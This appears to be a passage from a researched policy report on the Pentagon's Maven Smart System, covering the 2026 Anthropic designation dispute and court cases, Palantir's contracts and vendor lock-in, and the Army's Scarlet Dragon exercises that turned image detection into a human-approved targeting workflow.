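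Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

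Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. One of the two laws Hegseth used defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." or otherwise subvert a system. Michael gave the reasons for the designation in a four-page memo of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited the company's demands in the negotiations and its dealings with the press.

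On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave all parts of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and extended the prohibition to defense contractors, including Palantir in its work on MSS. Four days later, Feinberg ordered that MSS become a program of record, so the Pentagon was making the platform permanent while removing the model behind its language tools. It was also using MSS in the war with Iran. Amodei said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat operations, and Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months.

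### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had acted under two laws. The case over a 2010 law on national security systems came before Judge Lin in San Francisco. The other, over the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, came before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin sided with Anthropic, first in a preliminary injunction in March and then in a final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the 2010 law. By then the government had retreated from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect, and instead based its case on a loss of trust.

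The timing also hurt the government's case. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger. On 4 March, two days after writing his memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here", which makes it hard to believe that he thought he was dealing with a saboteur.

The government's best argument is that an officer planning an operation wants to know that the tools will be available, a concern that applies even if Anthropic would never sabotage them. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This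 uncertainty is a reason to choose another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was entirely free to do, but it is a weaker justification for telling every defense contractor to shun the company.

The appeals court was more deferential, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its own or its contractors' systems posed a risk the law covered, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over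 Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued in the petition that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

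The litigation has affected Maven less than the attention it received would suggest. The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout, so Lin's rulings did not reopen the Pentagon's systems to Claude. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would only allow the Pentagon to use Claude again, and Palantir would not have to put the model back into MSS.

### Replacing Claude

Palantir's executives have presented the change as easy. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer, told investors, "We have a product that allows you to switch out models" (quoted in Prior, 2026, *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban*). He also described bringing in a model from chipmaker Nvidia and finding, within 24 hours, five tasks on which it beat leading competitors.

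Michael made the job sound harder, telling an interviewer that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that putting a model on classified systems took far more work than running it on a public cloud. Both men may be right, since AIP could pass a question to a different model, but only once that model was on the network. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version of Claude before they approve it for operations, according to the evidence before Judge Lin. A competitor's model would presumably need similar checks.

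Reuters found that MSS used many prompts and workflows made with Anthropic's Claude code, The Jerusalem Post reported. A prompt is a written instruction to a model, and a workflow may string several prompts together. If one prompt asks for a list of vehicles in a fixed format and a program then reads the list, a new model could break the program by adding a sentence of explanation at the top, even if its answer is correct. Someone has to find and fix such problems, and in a targeting system this has to be done carefully.

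The 180 days ran out at the beginning of September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the department's classified work had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said all the MSS and Palantir work had moved "months ago".

The department as a whole seems to have finished roughly when he said it would. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, and Prensa Libre carried the story in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). A Korean account of the same story, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), gives the end of August as the original target and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. It puts the delay at about two months,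 but the dates suggest little more than one.

The date MSS itself moved off Claude is less certain. Michael's "months ago" would mean early summer or before, when much of the department was still using Claude. The BBC's account names Maven as a system through which the Pentagon had used Claude, but does not distinguish its migration from the rest of the department's. Prior, writing mainly for investors, still described MSS on 30 August as running Claude "at its core". Michael was in the best position to know, but he had also led the negotiations with Anthropic and had strong reasons to make the change look painless.

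The same caution applies to his account of the results. He said that MSS users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either, but he gave no measurements. Users may also have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude, because a model on a classified network does not change until someone installs a new version, and the Pentagon had little reason to keep updating a product it was removing.

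### How the two disputes differ

Google gave up the contract because its employees objected to helping with war at all, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep working with the Pentagon. It had sought national security work, accepted Claude's use in intelligence analysis and cyber operations, and raised no objection to how the military had used Claude in the operation that Michael cited. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but he was still exchanging contract drafts with Michael after Trump's order.

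The government treated the two companies very differently. Pentagon officials criticised Google, sometimes sharply. In 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the company's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. But the Pentagon let the contract run out and went on doing business with Google. Anthropic had asked for much less, yet the government threatened it with compulsion, banned it from federal work and tried to cut it off from every firm that supplied the military.

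The difference is partly political, since Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic in openly ideological terms, but the Pentagon also needed Anthropic more than it had needed Google. In 2018 Google was one of several firms writing detectors for a pilot project whose first users had unplugged the software. By 2026 Claude was the only leading language model on the classified networks, and the military was using the platform that contained it to fight a war. A supplier in that position has bargaining power even if it never uses it, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting a "veto power" over operations. That helps explain the anger, but not why he chose a penalty meant for saboteurs when he could have ended the contract.

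The outcome also shows that Anthropic's bargaining power was temporary. Replacing the company took months and ran past the deadline, but three competitors, including Google, were willing to accept the terms it had refused. Michael has since called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake and promised that it will never be "single-threaded" again. His promise covers only the models, and Palantir is still the sole supplier of the platform they connect to.

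## How Palantir became the main contractor

News reports have often described Palantir as the company that took over Project Maven from Google. The Next Web (2019) did so in December 2019, relying on a Business Insider report. That report cited a person familiar with the project, who said Palantir was building AI to analyse drone video and that its staff called the work "Tron", after the 1982 film. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* says instead that Microsoft and Amazon stepped in.

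Neither version fits the contracts. Google was a subcontractor of ECS Federal, which stayed on as lead contractor after Google's contract ended. According to The Intercept (2019), that was in March 2019. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) calls the takeover story questionable because public records don't make clear what Amazon and Microsoft went on doing for Maven. If Business Insider's source was right, some of Palantir's work resembled Google's, but its main contribution was the platform that became the Maven Smart System (MSS).

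### ECS Federal and the early contracts

The Army signed Maven's contracts because the Maven team and the Army Research Laboratory had jointly asked companies for proposals. The Army awarded the first contract to ECS on 29 September 2017. SAM Daily's *Award Notice for Machine Learning and Computer Vision Engineering Services effort* (2017) puts the contract's value at $36.9 million, so Google's $9 million would have been about a quarter of the total.

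ECS's later contracts were larger. WashingtonExec's *ECS Picks Up $79M Army Contract for Machine Learning, Computer Vision Engineering* (2018) reports that the Army awarded ECS $78.8 million and immediately committed $40 million of research money to the contract. This appears to be the contract that HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists as worth up to $189.9 million after an extension to August 2022. Martin (2020) reported that ECS won a further $85.4 million in early 2020 to develop algorithms over three years, apparently also for Maven. By the time the Pentagon was planning to move Maven to a new owner, three research contracts had brought ECS more than $364 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD*.

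Several other organisations shared the work. Poulson found from public records that Amazon and Microsoft had received at least $50 million. A firm called MORSE had its own contract, and Carnegie Mellon University led a group of academic institutions. Rebellion Defense, a Palantir competitor, also contributed, reportedly without success.

Palantir is the main contractor for MSS, but not for everything the Pentagon calls Maven. ECS stayed on after Palantir arrived, and *The NGA Maven Program* (ECS, 2026) still describes the company as a "prime" integrator for NGA Maven. NGA has also paid other companies to label images. Its *Contract Announcements* (2026) lists a one-year, $24 million contract with Scale AI from July 2024 and a contract with Enabled Intelligence from September 2025 that has a ceiling of $708.3 million.

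### Paying for software as research

ECS's first contract came from one of the broad agency announcements that let the Maven team treat its software as permanent research. Reviewers could judge each proposal on its merits, without needing competing offers for the same thing. The Army received only one bid for each of ECS's 2018 and 2020 contracts, which is less concerning for research than it would be for ordinary equipment such as trucks.

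The 2018 contract was also a "cost-plus-fixed-fee" contract, under which the government covers the contractor's allowable costs and pays a set fee on top. Nobody knows in advance how much work a better detector will take, so a company might refuse to name a fixed price or name a very high one. But under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government bears most of the risk if the work costs more than expected, so it has to monitor the contractor closely.

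### The inspector general's review

In January 2022, the DoD Inspector General published *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven*, which checked whether officials were monitoring five agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2020. Three were contracts with ECS, one was the contract with MORSE, and the last was a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon and its partners. The evaluators compared the paperwork with federal rules and interviewed the officials involved.

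Three people shared the supervision. A contracting officer at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland managed the terms, and a representative at the Army Research Laboratory followed the contractors' progress. The chief of Project Maven, Drew Cukor for most of the period, served as technical monitor on all five agreements.

The inspector general found that officials had monitored Maven's contractors properly. They met contractors and reviewed the finances every week, and checked the algorithms' performance in each round of testing and fielding. The developers produced an improved algorithm every six months. The representative said that Maven's chief spent considerable time on monitoring because few people in the department understood AI development.

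But the team had devised many of these checks as it went along, without writing them up as formal procedures. The inspector general warned that supervision could lapse as the project grew and staff changed, and that other AI programs would be unable to learn from Maven. The warning mattered in practice because Cukor left in late 2021 and the project was about to move to another agency.

The report makes two recommendations:

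1. Maven's chief should write down the procedures for monitoring AI contracts, including financial reviews, reporting and staffing, before the project moved.
2. The assistant secretary of defense for acquisition should review Maven's methods and decide whether to include any of them in Pentagon policy, training or other programs.

The inspector general closed the first recommendation before publication because the team had supplied a description of roles, a standard operating procedure and a guide to Maven's acquisitions. The acquisition office agreed to the second and suggested that some of the methods might suit the Software Acquisition Pathway. That recommendation stayed open until the office could show the results of its review.

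The review was favourable but narrow. It tested whether officials had followed the rules for supervising contractors, but did not assess whether the algorithms were any good or the prices were fair. An earlier evaluation of Project Maven, from November 2019, is classified.

### Cukor and Palantir

Cukor had known Palantir's software since 2011, when he helped the US military start using it in Afghanistan. A decade earlier, he had kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables. The software could combine information from separate sources, such as fingerprints and weather patterns that might help explain how the Taliban made bombs. Kraus writes that it had 250 users within eight weeks. It once showed that US forces had raided the same location at least 20 times.

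Project Maven had a similar problem with scattered information. Its first users saw the algorithms' detections in whatever program they already used to watch drone video. In 2018 Cukor began working with a few organisations, including Palantir and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, on a platform to show the video, the detections and other data together. Palantir's prototype largely won out and later became MSS.

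Palantir needed the business because its work for the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down. One member of the Maven team said the project "brought Palantir back to life". Cukor's history with Palantir makes it fair to ask whether he favoured a supplier he already liked. He tried other developers' prototypes, which counts against that, but there seems to be no public account of how the team compared them.

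On 29 September 2020, three years to the day after ECS's first award, the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $91.2 million under the same broad agency announcement. That was about a quarter of what ECS had received from its three research contracts. These details come from Army Contracting Command's *Justification Review Document for Limited Sources Justification* (2023), a redacted explanation of a later purchase. Palantir used the contract to build MSS on top of its existing commercial platform, testing it with users during development.

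Palantir had worked on Maven for about two years by then, so if the Pentagon paid for that earlier work, it must have done so in some other way. Poulson identifies another Palantir AI contract that had paid out $56.1 million by May 2023, but does not establish what it was for. The inspector general's review is the only public review of how the Maven team managed its suppliers. It did not cover the September 2020 contract, which produced MSS, because the newest agreement it examined was seven months older.

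### "Only one responsible source"

Palantir's research contract could run no later than December 2022. By then the military wanted to keep using MSS, which meant buying licenses. In April 2023 Army contracting officials prepared to buy five months of licenses and on-site support from Palantir (Poulson puts the price at $13 million). They did not intend to invite competitors, so the law required them to explain why.

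The officials explained that Palantir had built MSS on its proprietary software, so nobody could use MSS without a Palantir license. They said other products lacked some of the functions the government required, and competing systems would have needed "dozens, if not hundreds" of additional data connections. Developing a replacement would take several years. They added that Palantir held more than 800 patents on aspects of the platform and that only its own staff knew enough to support it.

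Officials reached this conclusion after researching the market since September 2021, meeting weekly with vendors and looking at systems the government had built. From June to December 2022 they also regularly discussed one competing system that seemed to have potential. But the redactions hide the competitors' names and much of the comparison, so an outsider cannot judge whether officials were right to reject them.

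The argument is reasonable but somewhat circular. The Pentagon had paid Palantir to connect MSS to military data and adapt it to military users, and two and a half years later that work was a large part of why no other company could compete. Army Contracting Command correctly recorded the 2020 contract as competitive, but the companies were competing for research money and could not have known that they were also competing to become the only possible supplier of a system with more than 100,000 users.

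### What the government owns

According to Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, Cukor's rule was that the vendor would keep the intellectual property in its platform and the customer would own whatever it configured on top. The government usually tried to acquire the intellectual property in software it paid for, which would make a company with a valuable commercial product reluctant to sell to it.

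The terms of the 2020 contract look less favorable to the government than Cukor's rule. Army Contracting Command wrote that the government "does not own any rights to code developed in performance" of the contract. The government kept all its rights in the data and content it put into MSS, and received "government purpose rights" in any of its own training data, AI models and code that Palantir modified. Such rights normally let the government use the material and share it with other contractors for government work, but not for commercial purposes.

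If Palantir's engineers wrote new code to move a target from one stage of approval to the next, it might count as a configuration under Cukor's rule and belong to the government. The contract would give it to Palantir, unless the engineers had started from code that the government supplied. But the government would keep broad rights in an NGA model that finds ships, even after Palantir had adapted it.

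This helps explain how the Marine Corps can call MSS "government-owned" while the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer calls it Palantir's software-as-a-service product. The Pentagon owns the data and interfaces in MSS but does not appear to own the platform, so "government-owned" is misleading when applied to the software as a whole.

Under the known terms, if the Pentagon stopped paying, it could take its imagery, labels and models elsewhere, but it could not keep running MSS or hire another company to maintain it. The later contracts' ownership provisions are not public, so officials may have negotiated better terms since 2020.

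### The awards since 2024

The Army signed the largest Maven Smart System (MSS) contract in May 2024 on behalf of CDAO, the Pentagon's central AI office, which funded it. The contract had a ceiling of $480 million over five years and was meant to expand MSS from a prototype with a limited number of operators to thousands of users at five combatant commands and the Joint Staff. The first order was for $153 million, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*.

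HigherGov lists this as a sole-source contract that followed a successful prototype under an "other transaction" agreement. Such agreements let the Pentagon develop prototypes outside most normal purchasing rules. If the Pentagon chose the developer competitively and the prototype works, it can usually move to production without another competition. The 2020 research contract was a different kind of agreement, so there seems to have been another agreement between that contract and this one.

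In September 2024 the Army Research Laboratory gave Palantir a separate five-year contract, worth up to $99.8 million, to extend MSS to the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force. HigherGov's *Tradewinds Maven Smart System (MSS)* (2024) shows that the contract also covers related hardware. The Army awarded it through a commercial solutions opening, which resembles a broad agency announcement but is for commercial technology.

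The Marine Corps finalised a license for all Marines on 15 August 2025, within five months of a request from its operating forces (U.S. Marine Corps, *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2025). The license may have been an order under the $99.8 million contract, since the Army Research Laboratory took part, but the Marine Corps did not give a price or contract number.

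In May 2025, the Pentagon raised the ceiling of CDAO's contract by $795 million, to $1.275 billion. DefenseScoop's *'Growing demand' sparks DOD to raise Palantir's Maven contract* (2025) reports that a defense official attributed the increase to growing demand from the commands. An Army official said the change would make future licenses quicker to buy, but also said, "No acquisition decisions have been made." *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B* (Maher, 2025) correctly distinguishes this contract from the $99.8 million one, but its headline treats a higher ceiling as higher spending.

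The Pentagon's announcements indicate that the billion-dollar contract covered MSS work from the start, although CSIS says that work was added in fall 2025. In May 2024, the Pentagon described the original contract as being for the "Maven Smart System prototype", and the increase it announced a year later was for MSS licenses.

On 5 May 2025, NGA bought its own platform licenses from Palantir under a contract worth an estimated $28.3 million, including options it had not yet exercised. NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, said the purpose was to give more of its analysts access to MSS (MeriTalk, 2025). That September, NGA awarded Palantir a $646 million contract called Glacier Bay. NGA has not announced what that contract is for, so there is not yet enough evidence to count it as part of Maven's cost.

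The largest of these agreements is the least connected to Maven, because it covers Palantir's commercial products in general. The Army signed it on 31 July 2025 for ten years, with a ceiling of $10 billion. It combined 15 contracts held directly with Palantir and 60 related ones (U.S. Army, 2025). By about May 2026 the Army had committed only $13.8 million under it, according to HigherGov.

Some of that money was for MSS. HigherGov (2026) lists a one-year MSS order from January 2026, worth up to $3.2 million. *Palantir USG Delivery Order for MSS Field Service Support at Fort Knox* (Govly, 2026) lists a $188,093 Army order for a Palantir representative to support the Fifth Corps in Kentucky. That order is dated 2 March, a week before Steve Feinberg directed that all MSS contracts move to the Army agreement, so the move had already begun on a small scale.

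The table sets out the four awards. "Committed" means money that the government has legally obligated itself to pay.

| Award to Palantir | Buyer | What it covers | Ceiling or estimated value | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | CDAO | MSS, initially for five commands and the Joint Staff | $480 million, raised to $1.275 billion in May 2025 | $292.7 million by September 2025 |
| September 2024 | Army Research Laboratory | MSS for the military services | $99.8 million | $70.7 million by September 2025 |
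| May 2025 | NGA | MSS access for NGA analysts | $28.3 million | Not published |
| July 2025 | Army | Palantir's commercial products, including some MSS orders | $10 billion | $13.8 million by about May 2026 |

The contract ceilings can't be meaningfully added together because the Army agreement is meant to absorb existing contracts, so the total would count some work twice.

### Ceilings and actual orders

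The new ceiling allows the Pentagon to spend an average of $255 million a year, up from $96 million under the original $480 million ceiling, averaged over five years.

Actual orders quickly passed the first of these figures. The Pentagon committed $292.7 million in the contract's first 16 months, or about $220 million a year. That rate somewhat overstates the annual cost, because federal spending records show that the order ran until the end of May 2026. Spread over those two years, the total is about $146 million a year. The original ceiling would have lasted a little over two years at the higher rate and a little over three at the lower rate. Officials described the increase in the ceiling as preparation for future demand, but they would have needed a higher ceiling well before 2029 even if demand had stopped growing.

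All of the $292.7 million came through the first order, which had nearly doubled from its initial $153 million. That total was still less than a quarter of the new ceiling.

The 2023 licenses cost $13 million for five months, or about $31 million a year. After May 2024, the annual cost was at least four times as much. The number of users also grew greatly, and the published figures do not separate licenses from support or new development, so it is impossible to tell whether the price per user rose or fell.

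The military services committed the money in their contract faster, reaching about 71 percent of its $99.8 million by September 2025, with four years still to run.

### Dependence on one company

The Army's own 2023 explanation supports concerns about the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir. If a replacement would take several years, officials cannot credibly threaten to leave when they negotiate a price. Leaving has probably become harder since then, because each new group of users connects more data to MSS and builds more of its daily work around it. Replacing Claude inside MSS took months, and replacing the whole platform would be a much larger job.

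A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the most important question was whether Palantir would try to make MSS the military's main command-and-control platform. "That would lock them in for a decade," the official said. The official supported Feinberg's proposals overall, as long as the Pentagon carried them out well. Emelia Probasco, the Georgetown researcher, thought Palantir had wanted MSS to become a program of record and imagined that the status was "pretty good for business."

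Virginia Burger, an analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, urged people to look closely at the ties between technology executives and the Trump administration. She noted that Peter Thiel, Palantir's chairman, is very close to the vice president. Palantir told DefenseScoop it was proud to support the armed forces and referred questions about Maven to the Pentagon.

Palantir won its research contract near the end of Trump's first term, but the Biden administration declared the company the only possible supplier in 2023 and awarded both of the 2024 contracts. Political ties therefore cannot explain how Palantir got its position. The second Trump administration then raised the contract ceiling, signed the $10 billion agreement and ordered that MSS become a program of record. Political ties could have helped with this expansion, but Burger offered no evidence that they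 had influenced a particular award, and demand from the commands is enough to explain much of the growth.

Commands kept asking for MSS, and the services then bought it for their own forces, which is good evidence that it was better than what they had before. This demand is weaker evidence that MSS is better than what a competitor could have built with the same money and access to users, because no competitor had them.

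Another reply is that MSS is open to other companies' products. When Palantir won the 2024 contract, Shannon Clark, its head of defense growth, told reporters that the company would integrate any new sensor or AI tool the government wanted, Albon reported. In March 2026, Palantir described an example in which MSS took in detections from another firm's AI system and let users ask questions about them, according to CSIS. This openness makes the Pentagon less dependent on Palantir for detectors and language models, but it does much less to reduce dependence on the platform, since each product connected to MSS gives users another reason to keep using it.

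Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said its larger agreement with Palantir would be "one of many" such deals with software companies, according to Defense One's *The Army’s giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025). The Army defends the agreement mainly on cost. In the notice it published before signing, officials wrote that the agreement would end repeated negotiations and remove intermediaries' fees. Both savings are plausible. The officials also argued that only Palantir can directly provide its full range of commercial products, but that is true of almost any company and is not a reason to choose one.

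The Army promised that the agreement would "NOT substitute competition on ANY future programs", but only four months earlier it had cancelled plans for a separate $10 billion software competition (Bloomberg Government, *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy*, 2025). It ordered MSS in January 2026 without competition because it believed that only one company could supply the system. The agreement makes Palantir's products easy to buy, which gives a busy contracting officer less reason to organise a competition, even though it doesn't forbid one.

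The Defense Intelligence Agency has tried another approach with its intelligence system, MARS. A spokesperson told Axios that the agency had built it mainly from commercial products within a "modular open system architecture", which should make it easier to replace one part without replacing the rest. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Palantir is fighting the agency over the project. Palantir argues that the agency is spending heavily to build a system from scratch, with unreliable results, when it could buy a commercial one. A senior Trump administration official said that any company wanting to compete should get a fair chance.

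If Palantir is right about MARS, the Pentagon might pay more for independence and get a worse system. The agency disputes that it is building from scratch, and neither side has published test results that would settle the dispute. The case suggests competition would also be valuable for MSS, where other companies would be challenging Palantir, the established supplier.

The Army has promised to reassess its agreement with Palantir every 18 to 24 months, which puts the first review between January and July 2027. A serious review of MSS would need to establish how long it would now take to replace the system, how much it would cost to move the data and workflows, and which data and workflows the government has the right to take.

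## How Army exercises turned image detection into a targeting system

Palantir built the Maven Smart System (MSS), but the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did much to shape it. The corps is a headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, that commands four divisions and must be ready to deploy anywhere at short notice. In 2020 it began a series of exercises, called Scarlet Dragon, that turned software for finding objects in images into a system for choosing targets and sending them to weapons.

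### Why detection was not enough

Better image detection speeds up only the beginning of the targeting process. After a model draws a box around a vehicle in a satellite image, people still have to confirm what the vehicle is, fix its coordinates and check that it isn't next to a hospital or friendly troops. They also have to rank it against other targets, find a weapon that can reach it and get a commander's permission before anyone can fire.

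Staff did the rest by hand, moving information between programs. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the job used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". CSIS, which quotes him, adds that analysts sometimes worked from printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, who led Project Maven, estimated that people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

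Much of the work was done in office software. At nearly every command that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco visited or spoke with for *Beyond Targeting* (2026), someone joked that Microsoft Office was the main weapon system. Air strike planners kept their target lists in Excel and PowerPoint, and struggled to keep the copies at different commands consistent. If one headquarters removed a building from its list because civilians had moved in, another might still have it listed as a target, putting those civilians in danger.

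Artillery units also had trouble getting satellite images. Colonel Molly Solsbury, then the corps' chief data officer, said sensing tended to be the slowest part of the process, according to Breaking Defense's *Army, NRO Pioneer Direct Sat Imagery Downlink In ‘Scarlet Dragon’*.

### From intelligence to artillery

The Army first assigned an intelligence brigade to work with Project Maven. But Cukor wanted to connect intelligence with the units that fight, and he found allies in the 18th Airborne Corps. One was Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer who coordinated the corps' fire support. The other was its commander, Lieutenant General Erik Kurilla, who told his staff that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps".

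Kurilla judged progress by how efficiently the corps handled targets, not by whether developers had finished planned features. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) explains that this left the developers free to change direction. The move towards artillery also caused friction because it used money and technology that intelligence officials had expected to use for analysis.

The corps first tried MSS in August 2020, a month before the Army gave Palantir its own contract to develop the system. O'Callaghan said the test showed "the art of the possible", but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that it did not go especially well.

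### What changed between rounds

In the first live firing, in December 2020, soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank standing in the open at Fort Bragg. They passed its details to a Marine missile system, which hit it. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, said in August 2024 that the "digital target pass" had taken 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours, and that it now took less than one, C4ISRNET reported.

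The corps held a second round in March 2021 and a third in June, when it doubled the number of units and platforms. Each round exposed gaps that the corps worked on in the next. After the third, planners realised they had not practised enough with radar satellites, which can take images through cloud and at night, or with the poor data connections they might have in a war.

The corps worked on these problems in the fourth round, in October 2021, when it tested a direct link that sent commercial satellite images to Army terminals. NGA supplied imagery, and the software searched 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia for simulated targets, according to Army Times' *Army’s ‘Scarlet Dragon’ uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets*. The detectors now had to work on satellite images, whereas the original Maven models had analysed drone video.

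Aircraft were supposed to finish that round by dropping two guided bombs on a ten-digit grid reference, which fixes a point to the nearest metre, but bad weather prevented the drop. Solsbury said the corps had cut the time from sensor to shooter by nearly half since the first event, though officials would not disclose the actual time. If she was timing the same thing as Cogbill, the process still took about six hours.

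The sixth round, in January and February 2023, was much larger. Central Command was the main participant because Kurilla now led it and was still interested in the software. The Space Force joined for the first time. The Air Force dropped bombs in North Carolina, the Marine Corps dropped others, and soldiers fired rockets in Utah from HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher. An Air Force sergeant said in Fuentes (2023), *Data-centric exercise showcases joint capabilities, lethality*, that the Army found targets with the software and gave them to Air Force controllers on the ground, who passed them to the aircraft.

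The live strikes tested whether the coordinates were accurate and whether they reached a weapon in a form its crew could use. An error that nobody would notice on a slide is obvious when a bomb lands in the wrong place. But the strikes tested identification less well, because the organisers had placed the targets themselves and already knew what they were.

The sixth round was classified, so reporters could not judge how well the software worked. Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, who had succeeded Kurilla at the corps, said it had done better than expected on 70 percent of its aims. On the other 30 percent, he said, "we either met the mark or we fail", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *XVIII Airborne Corps, other units test their data prowess at Scarlet Dragon* (2023). O'Callaghan admitted that some things had not worked, but argued that the corps would not have been trying hard enough if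 everything had.

The series continued in December 2025, when an artillery brigade practised flying a HIMARS launcher on a transport plane while receiving target data through MSS, according to the U.S. Army's *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*.

### Engineers beside the users

Developers worked in cycles of about 90 days, timed to match the exercises. O'Callaghan set goals for each cycle instead of fixed requirements, as the Maven team's research contracts allowed. Companies changed the software, soldiers used it in an exercise, and the companies worked on the soldiers' complaints in the next cycle.

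Companies also sent engineers to sit with the users. At a development exercise in June 2023, Probasco and her colleagues watched the engineers teach soldiers and Marines to use the system and collect feedback on what was useful or frustrating. Palantir engineers accompanied the corps on some of its deployments abroad. In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate when the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

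Probasco confirmed that at least 21 companies took part, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. ECS Federal, still the lead contractor, added and dropped companies as needs changed. It sometimes assigned the same task to several companies, including two that designed the user interface and several that worked on computer vision. Some companies worked before they had a contract, or at a loss. Small start-ups could rarely afford that, so the arrangement probably favoured larger firms even when it was formally open to everyone.

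Many soldiers needed convincing. Joey Temple, an experienced targeting officer, refused even to see a demonstration in July 2021. The next month he helped with the evacuation of Kabul, where MSS mapped threats around the airport and he could see people moving around the planes. That changed his mind, Katrina Manson said in Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), although he still calls himself a skeptic.

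Soldiers also learned when to stop trusting the software. Probasco reports that they switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy falling. The first drone analysts in Somalia had also stopped using their algorithms, but the corps had developers on hand to fix the problem and another exercise within months.

### One detection, from image to strike

Public demonstrations and the published studies suggest that MSS would handle an enemy rocket launcher parked beside a road roughly as follows.

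1. Data arrive. Software collects satellite images, drone video, radar and other reports, and places them on a shared map. People decide where to point the sensors and which sources each user may see.

2. A model marks an object. The user chooses an algorithm and what to search for, and the model draws a yellow box around anything that fits. Blue boxes mark places to avoid, such as schools, hospitals and friendly forces. The launcher may be tiny. NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, put the typical object at about 2/100ths of one percent of a satellite image, in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*. In an image 10,000 pixels wide and 10,000 high, that is a patch about 140 pixels across.

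3. A person checks it. The software shows the analyst the box and the image beneath it. The analyst decides whether it really is a launcher, perhaps after comparing it with other sources.

4. It enters a target list. Software stores the launcher's details and sends them to everyone who has to review them, sometimes including allies. People decide whether it is a lawful target and how urgent it is.

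5. The software ranks the options. It compares the aircraft and artillery that could attack the launcher, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer reviews the list and picks one.

6. A person decides. Software forwards the request up the chain of command, and someone with the necessary authority approves or refuses it.

7. The order goes out. After approval, MSS can send the target and the order to fire straight to the Army's artillery control system, so nobody has to retype the coordinates. The artillery crew then fires. In the 2023 exercise, people still relayed targets to aircraft.

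8. People assess the result. Sensors look at the site again and the system stores the images and reports. Analysts judge whether the strike destroyed the launcher or whether someone needs to attack it again.

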